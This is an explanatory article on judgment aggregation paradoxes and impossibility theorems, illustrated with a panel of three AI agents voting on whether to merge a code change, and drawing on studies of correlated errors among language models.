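# Judgment aggregation paradoxes in groups of aligned AI agents

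## How a group of consistent agents can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' views on several connected yes/no questions into a joint view. The subject grew out of work on courts with more than one judge, and it applies to any panel that votes, including a panel of AI agents. Its starting point is that a group can contradict itself by majority vote even when every member reasons without fault.

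Suppose three software agents, A, B and C, must decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version of a shared body of code. Merging is right (M) if and only if the tests are adequate (T) and the change is within the authorised scope (S). The agents vote as follows.

| | T: the tests are adequate | S: the change is within scope | M: merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
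| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (2 to 1) |

The panel has accepted both conditions for merging but refused to merge, even though all three agents agree that those two conditions determine the decision.

None of the agents has made a logical mistake. A accepts both conditions and votes to merge. B votes against because it thinks the change goes beyond what anyone authorised. C also votes against, because it is satisfied with the scope but not the tests. The contradiction appears only in the bottom row, because different majorities accept T (A and B) and S (A and C). Only A is in both majorities, so only A has grounds for merging.

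At least one agent is wrong about the tests, since A and B think they are adequate and C does not. But each agent's judgments could all be true together, which is not possible for the panel's judgments in the bottom row. A person can therefore tell that at least one of the panel's judgments is false without reading the code.

### The vocabulary, applied to the merge panel

In the formal model from *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009), a proposition is a statement that one can accept or reject, such as T. The agenda is the set of propositions on which the group must judge, together with their negations. With ¬ for "not", the merge panel's agenda is {T, ¬T, S, ¬S, M, ¬M}. The model treats the link between the propositions, that M holds if and only if T and S both do, as a fixed background constraint.

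A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that one agent, or the group, accepts. A's is {T, S, M}, B's is {T, ¬S, ¬M} and C's is {¬T, S, ¬M}. A judgment set is consistent if everything in it can be true together under the merge rule. It is complete if it contains one member of each pair, T or ¬T, S or ¬S, M or ¬M. Three yes/no questions allow eight complete sets. Four of these are consistent, namely those of A, B and C, and {¬T, ¬S, ¬M}, the set of an agent that rejects both T and S.

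Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that it leaves no room for abstention, and he stresses that judging a proposition false differs from not judging it at all. An agent that never opened the test log has no basis for accepting either T or ¬T, but completeness requires it to accept one of them.

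A profile lists every member's judgment set. With three agents and four admissible sets for each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, and the table shows one of them. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into a collective judgment set. Issue-by-issue majority voting is the familiar example. For an agenda X and n agents with judgment sets J₁, …, Jₙ, List writes it as

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {p ∈ X : more than n/2 of the agents accept p}.

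For the merge profile, the formula gives {T, S, ¬M}, which is complete but inconsistent. A unanimity rule would give the empty set, since no proposition on the agenda has all three votes. The empty set is consistent but incomplete, and leaves the merge question unanswered.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) defines a paradox as a combination of a rule, a profile and a constraint in which every member's judgments satisfy the constraint but the rule's output does not. No single ingredient is enough to produce the contradiction. The same profile would produce none if A alone decided, and majority voting would produce none if all three agents agreed. A rule is collectively rational if consistent individual judgment sets always yield a consistent collective one. In most versions of the requirement, the collective set must also be complete.

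### From courts to any group that gives reasons

Two law professors at New York University, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, opened the modern discussion with *Unpacking the Court* (1986). They objected that theories of adjudication treated judging as a solitary act, though appeal judges almost always sit in panels. They first distinguished votes that express preferences from votes that express judgments. Children who choose between the cinema and miniature golf express preferences, and none of them is wrong. Three stewards who rule on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments. Their question has a correct answer, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Kornhauser and Sager treated judges' votes in court as judgments, like the stewards' votes.

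They then asked whether good judges make a good court. If each judge decides like cases alike, so does the court, but its rulings may not follow from a unified theory even when each judge's do. In their example, three judges, each with a different theory of free speech, rule on bans on misleading advertisements, leaflets in public places, and companies' taking part in referendum campaigns. By majority, the court upholds the first ban and strikes down the other two. That pattern fits none of the three theories, and there is no reason to expect any other unified theory to yield it. The merge panel is consistent in the same limited way, since it would return the same votes and so the same contradiction if given the same change again.

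As Mongin points out, the contradiction between reasons and verdict first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone, which also named it the "doctrinal paradox", although List and most of the field credit the 1986 article. It becomes central in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), which illustrates it with a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach, which is the pattern of A, B and C. The defendant is not liable if the court counts votes on liability, but is liable if it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results. For Kornhauser and Sager, the paradox is this disagreement between two ways of counting. They thought neither way was always better, and wanted judges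 to face the choice openly when it arose.

The philosopher Philip Pettit showed that the problem also arises outside courts. His *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) describes workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious and the protection effective. One majority can judge the danger serious and another judge the protection effective, while a third votes against the sacrifice. This requires no legal doctrine, only a group that bases its judgments on reasons, which is why Pettit preferred the word "discursive". He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a logical puzzle. It can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and overrule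 a majority on some question.

Pettit also showed that the dilemma can arise when conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and". The merge decision can be restated as a rule to block the change if its tests are inadequate or it exceeds its scope. Each ground has the support of only one agent in three, so the majority rejects both. But two of the three agents want to block the change, each on a different ground.

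The formal theory dates from List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They called the two conflicting demands "individual responsiveness" and "collective rationality", and proved that every rule sharing certain features with majority voting can also produce contradictions. Kornhauser and Sager had compared two procedures, which requires first sorting the questions into premises (T and S) and a conclusion (M). List and Pettit instead asked whether the whole set of propositions that a majority accepts is consistent, which requires no such sorting. "Discursive dilemma" has since come to mean a case where issue-by-issue majority voting over consistent judgment sets gives an inconsistent one.

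Mongin thinks the change has a drawback: a formal treatment of the court case makes the legal doctrine one more proposition on which the judges vote, when it may be closer to a command that binds them. The same problem would arise with software agents, because the people who deployed them would normally set the merge rule, and the agents could not vote it down. Treating the rule as a fixed constraint, as List does with contract law, resolves that part of Mongin's objection.

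The idea also has earlier sources. List notes that Vacca published a similar example in 1921, which the recent literature overlooked until 2009. In 1952 the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud extended the theory of voting from preferences to opinions of all kinds. Mongin reports that List and Pettit were unaware of Guilbaud's work when they wrote. The Marquis de Condorcet had observed in 1785 that majority votes between pairs of candidates can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He described the result as an inconsistent system of propositions, and Mongin takes this to mean that Condorcet already saw the problem as one of logic.

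### What it means for the agents to be aligned

So far the merge agents have only been consistent. Alignment also involves an agent's principal, the person or body it acts for. Here, an agent is aligned if its judgments are consistent and are the ones its principal would endorse given the agent's evidence. This narrow definition covers the agent's judgments but not its motives, its competence at gathering evidence or its conduct once a decision is made. It is useful because it assumes each agent's judgments are as good as one could ask, which leaves the voting rule as the only source of any problem.

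All three merge agents can meet the definition at once, in two quite different ways.

The agents may all serve one principal, such as the code's maintainer, but hold different evidence. B has seen a clean test report and a short work order that does not mention one of the altered files. C has read a later message that widened the order, and has also watched a test pass and fail at random. A has seen the message and the clean report. If the maintainer saw only one agent's evidence, he or she would judge as that agent does. Each agent is faithful, and like the stewards, they disagree about matters on which somebody is wrong. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, gives a human example in which experts on air pollution vote on whether particle levels in a city exceed a threshold, whether exceeding it would raise the risk of lung disease, and whether residents face a raised risk. Majorities can accept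 the first two propositions and reject the third, even though the experts have no conflicting aims. The experts also disagree about whether exceeding the threshold would raise the risk, whereas the merge agents all take their rule as given.

Alternatively, each agent may serve a different principal. A, B and C might have identical evidence but act for three teams with different standards for what makes tests adequate or how far a grant of authority extends. Perfectly faithful agents will then reproduce the disagreement among the people they serve. List takes an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether to have two legislative chambers. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would bring it. The radicals also wanted stability but expected two chambers to undermine it. The reactionaries expected two chambers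 to stabilise the regime and opposed them for that reason. The three groups were roughly equal in size, so one majority wanted stability, another believed two chambers would produce it, and a third opposed having two chambers.

The Assembly disagreed about a factual question, what two chambers would do, and better evidence might have narrowed that disagreement. It also disagreed about aims, specifically whether stability was desirable. List records both as judgments so that one formalism covers them, but he acknowledges that Elster described a mixture of preferences and beliefs. When agents share one principal, an agent that received all the evidence could apply that principal's standards and reach a consistent answer. If each agent has its own principal, sharing all the evidence may not change any votes, and there may be no person whose judgment the panel has failed to match.

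### When a group has judgments to contradict

Many collections of agents don't have this problem because they never make joint judgments. List contrasts an expert panel, which has a procedure for producing a joint statement, such as a vote or a rule for closing a discussion, with a crowd of pedestrians, which has none. Three coding agents that work for different companies and report to different managers are like the pedestrians. If one accepts T while another rejects M, no group has contradicted itself. The agents become a panel when some arrangement turns their outputs into a single answer that others will treat as the group's.

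The joint judgments must also concern linked questions. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) say that the contradiction requires at least three members and a decision that divides into at least two smaller ones. Even then, the group may not need to settle the smaller decisions together. They describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia picks the bistro and Lisa picks the rib restaurant, each for the food. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but picks the bistro because it is nearby. If the friends voted on what matters, food quality would win, and if they then voted on quality, the rib restaurant would win. In a direct vote on where to eat, the bistro wins. Kornhauser and Sager remark that it would be bizarre to tell Jane that her vote does not count because she cast it for convenience. The friends do not have to give anyone a joint account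 of their reasons, so the direct vote is enough.

A merge panel could also try voting on M alone, without voting on the reasons for it. The French Assembly did something like this, and List observes that it escaped open contradiction by never voting separately on whether stability was desirable or whether two chambers would bring it. But this works only while the questions a group votes on don't bear on each other, which is hard to arrange for a group that keeps making decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on the answer. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that this is the more common form of the dilemma, since it can arise even in groups whose members never agree on their reasons. Members may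 have backed the January and June decisions for different reasons, but both decisions are still on record.

Agents that work on one project for months are in the same position as the party. They may certify the test suite on Monday, approve a scope on Tuesday, and receive a change on Wednesday to which both rulings apply. If they then take a fresh majority vote on the merge, they can produce the bottom row of the table one entry at a time, without ever considering all three questions together.

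## When majority votes become inconsistent, and how often

A panel that keeps issuing rulings will eventually rule on linked questions, but only some links make it possible for majority rulings to contradict each other. This possibility depends only on the logical relations among the propositions on the agenda, so the people who deploy a panel can check for it before any agent votes.

### The condition on the agenda

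The inconsistency in the merge example comes from T, S and ¬M, which cannot all be true together, although any two of them can. Logicians call such an inconsistent set minimally inconsistent, meaning that removing any one member makes it consistent. The merge agenda has five other minimally inconsistent sets, {T, ¬T}, {S, ¬S}, {M, ¬M}, {M, ¬T} and {M, ¬S}, each with only two members.

When the number of agents is odd and at least three, issue-by-issue majority voting gives a consistent result for every profile if and only if no minimally inconsistent subset of the agenda has more than two members. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, call this requirement the "median property" and credit it to Nehring and Puppe. Agendas that meet it are also called "simple", as in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016).

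Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half the agents. So if one majority accepts p and another accepts q, some agent accepts both. That agent's judgments are consistent, so p and q can both be true. Majorities can therefore never accept an inconsistent pair, and if every inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda contains an inconsistent pair, the group's judgments are consistent.

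Three majorities need not have a member in common. In the merge panel, A and B accept T, A and C accept S, and B and C accept ¬M. Any two of these majorities share one agent, but no agent belongs to all three, and an agent that did would be inconsistent.

The same pattern can be built from any minimally inconsistent set with three or more members. Choose any three of its propositions, p, q and r. One agent accepts everything in the set except p, another everything except q, and a third everything except r. Each agent is consistent, because the set is inconsistent only as a whole. But p, q and r get two votes each and any other members get three, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. The merge panel is this construction applied to {T, S, ¬M}, with C leaving out T, B leaving out S, and A leaving out ¬M.

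The condition also shows that the rule "merge if and only if T and S hold" causes the problem only because it requires merging whenever both conditions hold. That requirement creates the inconsistent set of three, {T, S, ¬M}, while the ban on merging unless both hold creates only the pairs {M, ¬T} and {M, ¬S}. If the maintainer dropped the requirement and treated T and S as necessary but not sufficient, majority voting on T, S and M could never break the rule. The panel could then accept both conditions and still decline to merge.

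Relaxing the logic instead of the rule has much the same effect. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) describes a weaker logic in which every agenda has the median property, so majority voting is always consistent by that logic's standard. But T, S and ¬M then no longer count as inconsistent, and accepting T and S does not commit the panel to M.

### How often a panel contradicts itself

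An agenda that permits contradictions may still produce few of them. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, worked out how many to expect. Let a be the number of agents that accept both T and S, b the number that accept only T, c the number that accept only S, and d the number that accept neither. A panel of n agents, with n odd, contradicts itself exactly when

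a + b > n/2, a + c > n/2 and a < n/2.

These inequalities correspond to a majority for T, a majority for S and a majority against M.

With three agents, if a = 1, then b and c must each be at least 1, which uses all three agents. If a = 0, then b and c must each be at least 2, which would take four. So the panel contradicts itself only when one agent holds A's judgments, one holds B's and one holds C's. Three agents can hold these judgments in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. If each agent is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets, independently of the others, then all 64 profiles are equally likely and the rate of contradiction is 6/64, or 9.4%.

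Larger groups call for a shortcut. When the four judgment sets are equally likely, an agent's votes on T and S behave like two separate tosses of a fair coin. A majority accepts T half the time and S half the time, so the group accepts both conditions a quarter of the time. Some of those cases are harmless, because more than half the agents accept both conditions and therefore M as well. Subtracting them gives

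P(contradiction) = 1/4 − P(more than half the agents accept M).

Each agent accepts M with probability 1/4. In a panel of three, the chance that at least two accept it is 10/64, and 16/64 − 10/64 is again 6/64. As the group grows, the share of agents that accept M gets closer to 1/4, so majorities for M become very rare and the rate of contradiction approaches 25%. List's figures are 21.6% for 11 agents and 24.9% for 31.

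Real agents do not vote as if by flipping fair coins, and in large groups small departures from even odds greatly change how often majority votes are inconsistent. The table gives some of List's results. Its left-hand column shows the percentage chances that an agent accepts both conditions, only T, only S, or neither.

| Both / only T / only S / neither | 3 agents | 11 agents | 101 agents | 1,001 agents |
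|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

The law of large numbers explains what happens in each row as the group grows. With the odds 26 / 25 / 25 / 24, about 51% of agents in a very large group accept T, 51% accept S and only 26% accept M, so the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty as the group grows. With the odds 24 / 27 / 25 / 24, only 49% accept S, so the chance approaches zero. The bottom row matters more for panels of realistic size. In that row, 55% of agents accept M, so the chance of a contradiction also approaches zero, but it more than doubles between three agents and 11 before it starts to fall.

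List assumed that every agent has the same odds. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) drops that assumption. An adversary chooses each agent's odds from a fixed menu to make a contradiction as likely as possible, and each agent then votes at random according to its odds, independently of the others. The agents' leanings can therefore be correlated in any way, as long as the noise is independent. If every option on the menu gives each judgment set at least some minimum probability, the highest contradiction rate the adversary can achieve is zero, exponentially small in the number of agents n, of order 1/√n, or at least some constant however large n becomes. The 1/√n rate arises only when the conclusion depends on a single premise, so it is ruled out for a panel of two or more under the merge rule.

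Two examples show the difference. If the menu offers only odds under which an agent accepts both conditions with probability 64% or 70%, the adversary's chance of causing a contradiction shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If the menu contains the even odds and a version with 32% each for "both", "only T" and "only S", contradictions persist even when the adversary tries to prevent them. The theorem also covers cases that List's limit theorems left open, including the even odds, where the rate of contradictions stays constant in large groups, in line with the 25% limit.

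All these rates depend on what we assume is equally likely. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, the 2005 version of List's paper, also considers the case where every combination of the head counts a, b, c and d is equally likely. With three agents, there are 20 such combinations and one is contradictory, so the rate drops from 9.4% to 5%.

A more radical change of model lowers the rate of inconsistency further. Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, let each agent hold a whole theory, meaning a list of the possible worlds it has not ruled out. Agents then revise their theories by averaging those of others with similar views. An agent ends up inconsistent only if the average rules out every possible world, which happened less than 2% of the time. Extra issues made this rarer still, since each one doubles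 the number of worlds to rule out. Under the merge rule, extra conditions make inconsistency more common, as the next calculations show.

Evidence from real votes is limited. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 California referendum, in which voters accepted two related environmental measures and rejected a third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. If the ballot had also included a question on the combination as a whole, a majority would presumably have rejected it, contradicting the majority verdicts on the individual measures.

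### How competence changes the rate

Now suppose the votes depend on the truth. T and S are both true, so merging is right, and each agent judges each condition correctly with probability r. All these judgments are independent, both between agents and within each agent.

At r = 0.6, an agent accepts both conditions with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a large group, about 60% of agents accept T, 60% accept S and 36% accept M, so the group almost surely contradicts itself. The majority is right about both conditions but wrong about the merge, because an agent votes for M only if it is right about both. The group contradicts itself 12% of the time with three agents, 40% with 11 and about 96% with 101.

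The contradiction fades in large groups only if more than half the agents get both conditions right, which requires r² > 0.5, or r > 0.707. List proved that with k conditions, all of them true, the threshold is the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.933 for ten conditions and approaches 1 as k increases.

Even small panels can vote inconsistently on a checklist of that length. Suppose three agents are each right 90% of the time on each of ten conditions. Their majority is right about any one condition with probability 0.972 and about all ten with probability 0.75. But a single agent accepts all ten with probability 0.35, so a majority votes to merge with probability only 0.28. In 47% of cases, the panel accepts every condition but refuses to merge.

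Large groups of competent agents avoid this problem when a condition is false. For example, if S is false and r is above one half, most agents accept T and reject both S and M, which is consistent and correct. In large groups, contradictions therefore occur mainly on changes that deserve merging. In those cases, the group needs a decision rule to determine which of the conflicting votes to trust.

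These thresholds assume that whether an agent is right about T is independent of whether it is right about S. This will often be false. For example, an agent that has opened the current version of the change may get both right, and one that has opened an outdated copy may get both wrong. List points out that if each agent is right about T exactly when it is right about S, the agent is as reliable on M as on either condition, and the contradiction cannot occur. At r = 0.6, 60% of a large group would then vote to merge.

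List also compares the result with the voting cycles that Condorcet described. If voters are even slightly more likely to rank the best candidate first than any other candidate, cycles disappear as the electorate grows. But the discursive dilemma becomes almost certain when all the conditions are true and voters are only slightly better than chance at judging each one.

A theorem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) seems at first to imply the opposite. It covers estimates of quantities as well as yes/no questions, with the group adopting the median answer to each. For a yes/no question, the median is the majority verdict. Median estimates of quantities can be inconsistent in the same way. In one example, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates of 106,000 euros and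 26 million workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion.

The theorem assumes that agents judge independently, are equally able and are competent on every issue. On a yes/no question, competence means a better than even chance of being right, whatever the facts are. As the group grows, the probability that it is right about each issue tends to 1. Because the true answers are consistent with one another, the probability of an inconsistent result tends to 0.

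The two results are compatible because the theorem requires competence on every issue, including the conclusion. At r = 0.6, an agent has only a 36% chance of being right about M when merging is right, so it is not competent on M and the theorem does not apply. Once r exceeds 0.707, the agent is competent on M too, and contradictions fade, consistent with List's threshold.

Dietrich and List themselves call the assumptions of this theorem "very unrealistic". Equal ability is the easiest to give up, since the agents only need to be competent on average. Independence is harder to replace, because group members talk to one another, read the same evidence and work in the same conditions. The agents also can't be competent in all circumstances, since evidence sometimes misleads.

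They therefore prove another theorem, in which the "situation" includes every influence that the agents share. Once the situation is fixed, the agents' errors can plausibly be independent, but their competence varies from one situation to the next. The theorem requires only a tendency towards competence. For example, a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as a 40% chance. Larger groups are still more accurate on issues where this holds. But unless competence is guaranteed, their accuracy levels off below certainty, and it no longer follows that contradictions disappear.

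In the merge example, the test report might be clean only because the test suite skipped the altered files. Agents that rely on the report will then tend to accept T, and adding more of these agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### When agents share their errors

Several copies of one language model are an extreme case of shared influence. If the copies always judge alike, they cannot produce the paradox, because the majority's judgments are the same as each copy's. But they also make the same mistakes, so a hundred copies are no more reliable than one.

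In practice, copies of a model differ somewhat because models generate answers partly at random. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much this variation helps when copies vote, using 13 open-weight models. The study converted the correlation ρ between the copies' successes into an effective number of independent agents, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) for N copies. Averaged over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 depending on the model, so 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. When the copies answered separately, increasing their number from two to 30 improved the vote's accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

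These figures may be too pessimistic for stronger models. All 13 models were small, and most answered before reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower average correlation, 0.66 against 0.81 for the rest, and voting among 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points over a single copy.

The correlation arises because some questions are harder for a model than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this effect from chance variation on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know. The errors of two copies correlate at 0.91 in its main data set, but almost no correlation remains after subtracting the copies' average error on each question. This matches Dietrich and List's assumption that agents err independently once the situation is fixed.

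Copies of one model can therefore still produce the paradox, but only on cases where the model's judgments vary from copy to copy. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of accepting T and an 80% chance of accepting S on a given change. It will then accept both at least 60% of the time, however the two judgments are related, so a large group of copies will vote to merge. In general, a large group of copies can accept T and S but reject M only if the model accepts at least one of the conditions no more than 75% of the time.

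Using different models makes their errors overlap less, but much of the overlap remains. In the Fermi study, answers from different models had errors that correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key explain only a small part of this correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The best five-model team that Fortuna and Bertalanič could assemble had an error correlation of 0.37 and was equivalent to about two independent agents. The team answered 83.2% of questions correctly, while its strongest member alone answered 86.8% correctly.

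Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate, as a benchmark of Colombian law shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent voters with the models' average accuracy of about 0.75 would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the weaker models alone don't explain the shortfall.

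The 87% figure should be read with some care because Manrique and colleagues do not compare it with a chance baseline. If only two models fail a question with three wrong options, they will choose the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, and more often if one option is especially tempting. Some of the hardest questions were also defective or depended on a document the models did not have.

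*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how often 38 models failed together on ten benchmarks, correcting for chance and for how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. On its scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. It also measured how different the models were by testing how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' writing together. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different, which was still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relationship with shared failure, which averaged 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. A panel's designer therefore cannot judge independence by whether the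 agents seem to express different ideas.

Giving all the agents the same evidence can lead them to make the same errors, even when the models differ. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested panels of three models on 200 radiology questions. One panel combined large models from three developers: Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. When all three received the same passages from a reference work, the panel's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87%, but the number of questions on which all three chose the same wrong option also rose, from 14 to 18. That increase is small, and the average across all four panels rose only from 5.9% to 6.5% of questions. Still, 18 of this panel's 26 errors with the shared passages were unanimous, and neither recounting the votes nor checking for contradictions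 would have revealed them.

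## The impossibility theorems

The contradictions so far arose under majority voting, and the impossibility theorems limit how far a different voting rule can remedy them. Each theorem starts from conditions that a reasonable rule would seem to meet. It shows that, for certain agendas, either no rule meets them all or the only rule that does is one few groups would want.

### List and Pettit's theorem

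List and Pettit proved the first theorem about judgment sets in 2002, using four conditions on an aggregation rule F. In the table, 𝒥 is the set of all consistent and complete judgment sets on the agenda (the merge agenda has four such sets). The value δᵢ(p) is 1 if agent i accepts p and 0 otherwise.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives an answer for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets. | The domain of F is 𝒥ⁿ. |
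| Collective rationality | The group's judgment set is always consistent and complete. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ 𝒥 for every profile. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which agent holds which judgment set. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(Jσ(1), …, Jσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the agents. |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which agents accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. | One function f from {0, 1}ⁿ to {0, 1} settles everything: p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) if and only if f(δ₁(p), …, δₙ(p)) = 1. |

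Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on T to depend only on the agents' judgments on T. Neutrality requires the same support to have the same effect on every proposition, so if the votes of A and B are enough to carry T, they are also enough to carry S or ¬M.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all four conditions when the agenda contains two logically unconnected propositions and their conjunction. On the merge agenda, M serves as the conjunction. Majority voting among an odd number of agents satisfies every condition except consistency. A two-thirds rule and a unanimity rule also treat all agents alike and all propositions alike, so the theorem applies to them.

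For three agents, the proof needs only the profile from the running example. Two agents support T (A and B), two support S (A and C), and two support ¬M (B and C). Under systematicity, the panel's verdict on a proposition depends only on which agents support it, and anonymity means that only their number matters. The panel must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the panel accepts none, completeness forces it to accept ¬T, ¬S and M, which is also inconsistent because merging requires both conditions.

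The same argument works for any larger odd number n of agents if newcomers join A, B and C in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting T, S and M and the other rejecting all three. Each pair adds one supporter to T, one to S and one to ¬M, so these three propositions still have equal support, with (n + 1)/2 votes each. With an even number of agents, half can accept M and half reject it. The rule must then accept both M and ¬M, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. The even case depends on a tie, but as List and Pettit point out, the odd case shows that ties are not the source of the problem.

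In a 2004 paper, List and Pettit traced the problem to how little information such a rule can use. Independence and anonymity reduce the merge profile to three counts: two to one for T, two to one for S, and two to one against M. Another panel would produce the same counts if two agents accepted T and S but refused to merge, while the third rejected both conditions and wanted to merge. Every member of that second panel contradicts itself. A rule that works from the counts must give both panels the same result, so it cannot use the fact that A, B and C are consistent. One can take this as an explanation of the paradox and keep the conditions, or conclude, as the mathematician Donald Saari did about preferences, that anyone who wants consistent output should avoid a rule that ignores whether its inputs are consistent.

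### Which agendas leave only a dictator

Later theorems relax some of List and Pettit's conditions, which may seem too strong. They replace anonymity with the weaker requirement that the rule not be a dictatorship, under which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed agent. Some also weaken systematicity to independence but add unanimity preservation, which requires the group to adopt any judgment set that all its members hold.

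The merge panel can satisfy these weaker conditions by accepting each of T, S and M only if every agent accepts it, and accepting its negation otherwise. All the agents accept M exactly when they all accept both T and S, so the result always obeys the merge rule. This unanimity rule also treats the agents alike. It gives up only neutrality, because the panel needs the support of all three agents to accept T but only one to accept ¬T. In the running example, the panel would reject T, S and M.

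Every rule that meets the weaker conditions on the merge agenda works in much the same way. To see why, we say a set of agents is "winning" for a proposition if the panel accepts the proposition when exactly those agents do. If exactly the agents in C accept T and exactly those in D accept S, then only the agents in both sets, C ∩ D, accept M. The panel must accept M if and only if it accepts T and S, so C ∩ D is winning for M if and only if C is winning for T and D is winning for S.

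Because the rule preserves unanimity, the whole panel is winning for all three propositions. Substituting the whole panel for D shows that T and M have the same winning sets, and substituting it for C shows the same for S and M. The overlap of any two winning sets is therefore winning. It follows that the overlap of all the winning sets is itself winning, and it is the smallest such set, G. G has at least one member because the panel cannot accept a proposition that every agent rejects. The panel accepts any of the three propositions exactly when every member of G accepts it, so each member of G has a veto and the agents outside G have no influence.

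This way out no longer works if the panel must also decide whether to keep the change on file (K), which is right if and only if at least one of T and S holds. If G has two or more members, one of them could accept T but not S while every other agent accepts S but not T. All the agents then accept K, so the panel must accept it too. But members of G veto both T and S, so the panel rejects both and has no basis for K. The panel can always avoid this only if G has a single member, who is then a dictator.

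On the original agenda, a rejection can lead only to further rejections. Rejecting T means rejecting M, and rejecting M while accepting T means rejecting S. Adding the new question, K, allows a rejection to lead to an acceptance as well, because an agent that rejects T but accepts K must accept S.

Formally, p conditionally entails q if p and some set Y of propositions on the agenda together entail q, where Y is consistent with p and also with ¬q. An agenda is "totally blocked" if chains of conditional entailments lead from every proposition on it to every other. The 2015 paper *Aggregation of Votes* describes this roughly as being able to deduce any position on any issue from any position on any other. The agenda with K is totally blocked, but the original merge agenda is not.

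The general theorems identify exactly which agendas allow only dictatorial aggregation rules. *Arrow's theorem in judgement aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves the result in the first row of the table below. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) proves the third, and List credits the second and fourth to Nehring and Puppe (2010). All four results assume at least three agents, universal domain and collective rationality.

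| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships |

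Each row works in both directions. If an agenda lacks the property on the left, some other rule meets the conditions.

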